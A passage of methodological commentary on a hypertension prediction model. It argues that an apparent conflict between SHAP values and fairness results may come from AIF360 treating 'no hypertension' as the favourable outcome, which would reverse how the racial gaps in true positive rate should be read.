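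Reporting SHAP values alongside error rates also exposes an inconsistency that would be hard to notice from either alone. According to the SHAP values, older age and a higher body mass index raise the predicted risk. Yet in the fairness results, older people and people with a high body mass index are *less* likely to get a positive prediction. One possible explanation is that the fairness software, AIF360, treats the outcome the user marks as favourable as the positive one. If that was "no hypertension", the published true positive rates are the shares of people without hypertension whom the model classified correctly. The 11-point difference would then mean fewer false alarms for Hispanic people, not more detected cases, and the lower figure for African American people would mean more false alarms. That would fit a model in which being African American raises the predicted risk.
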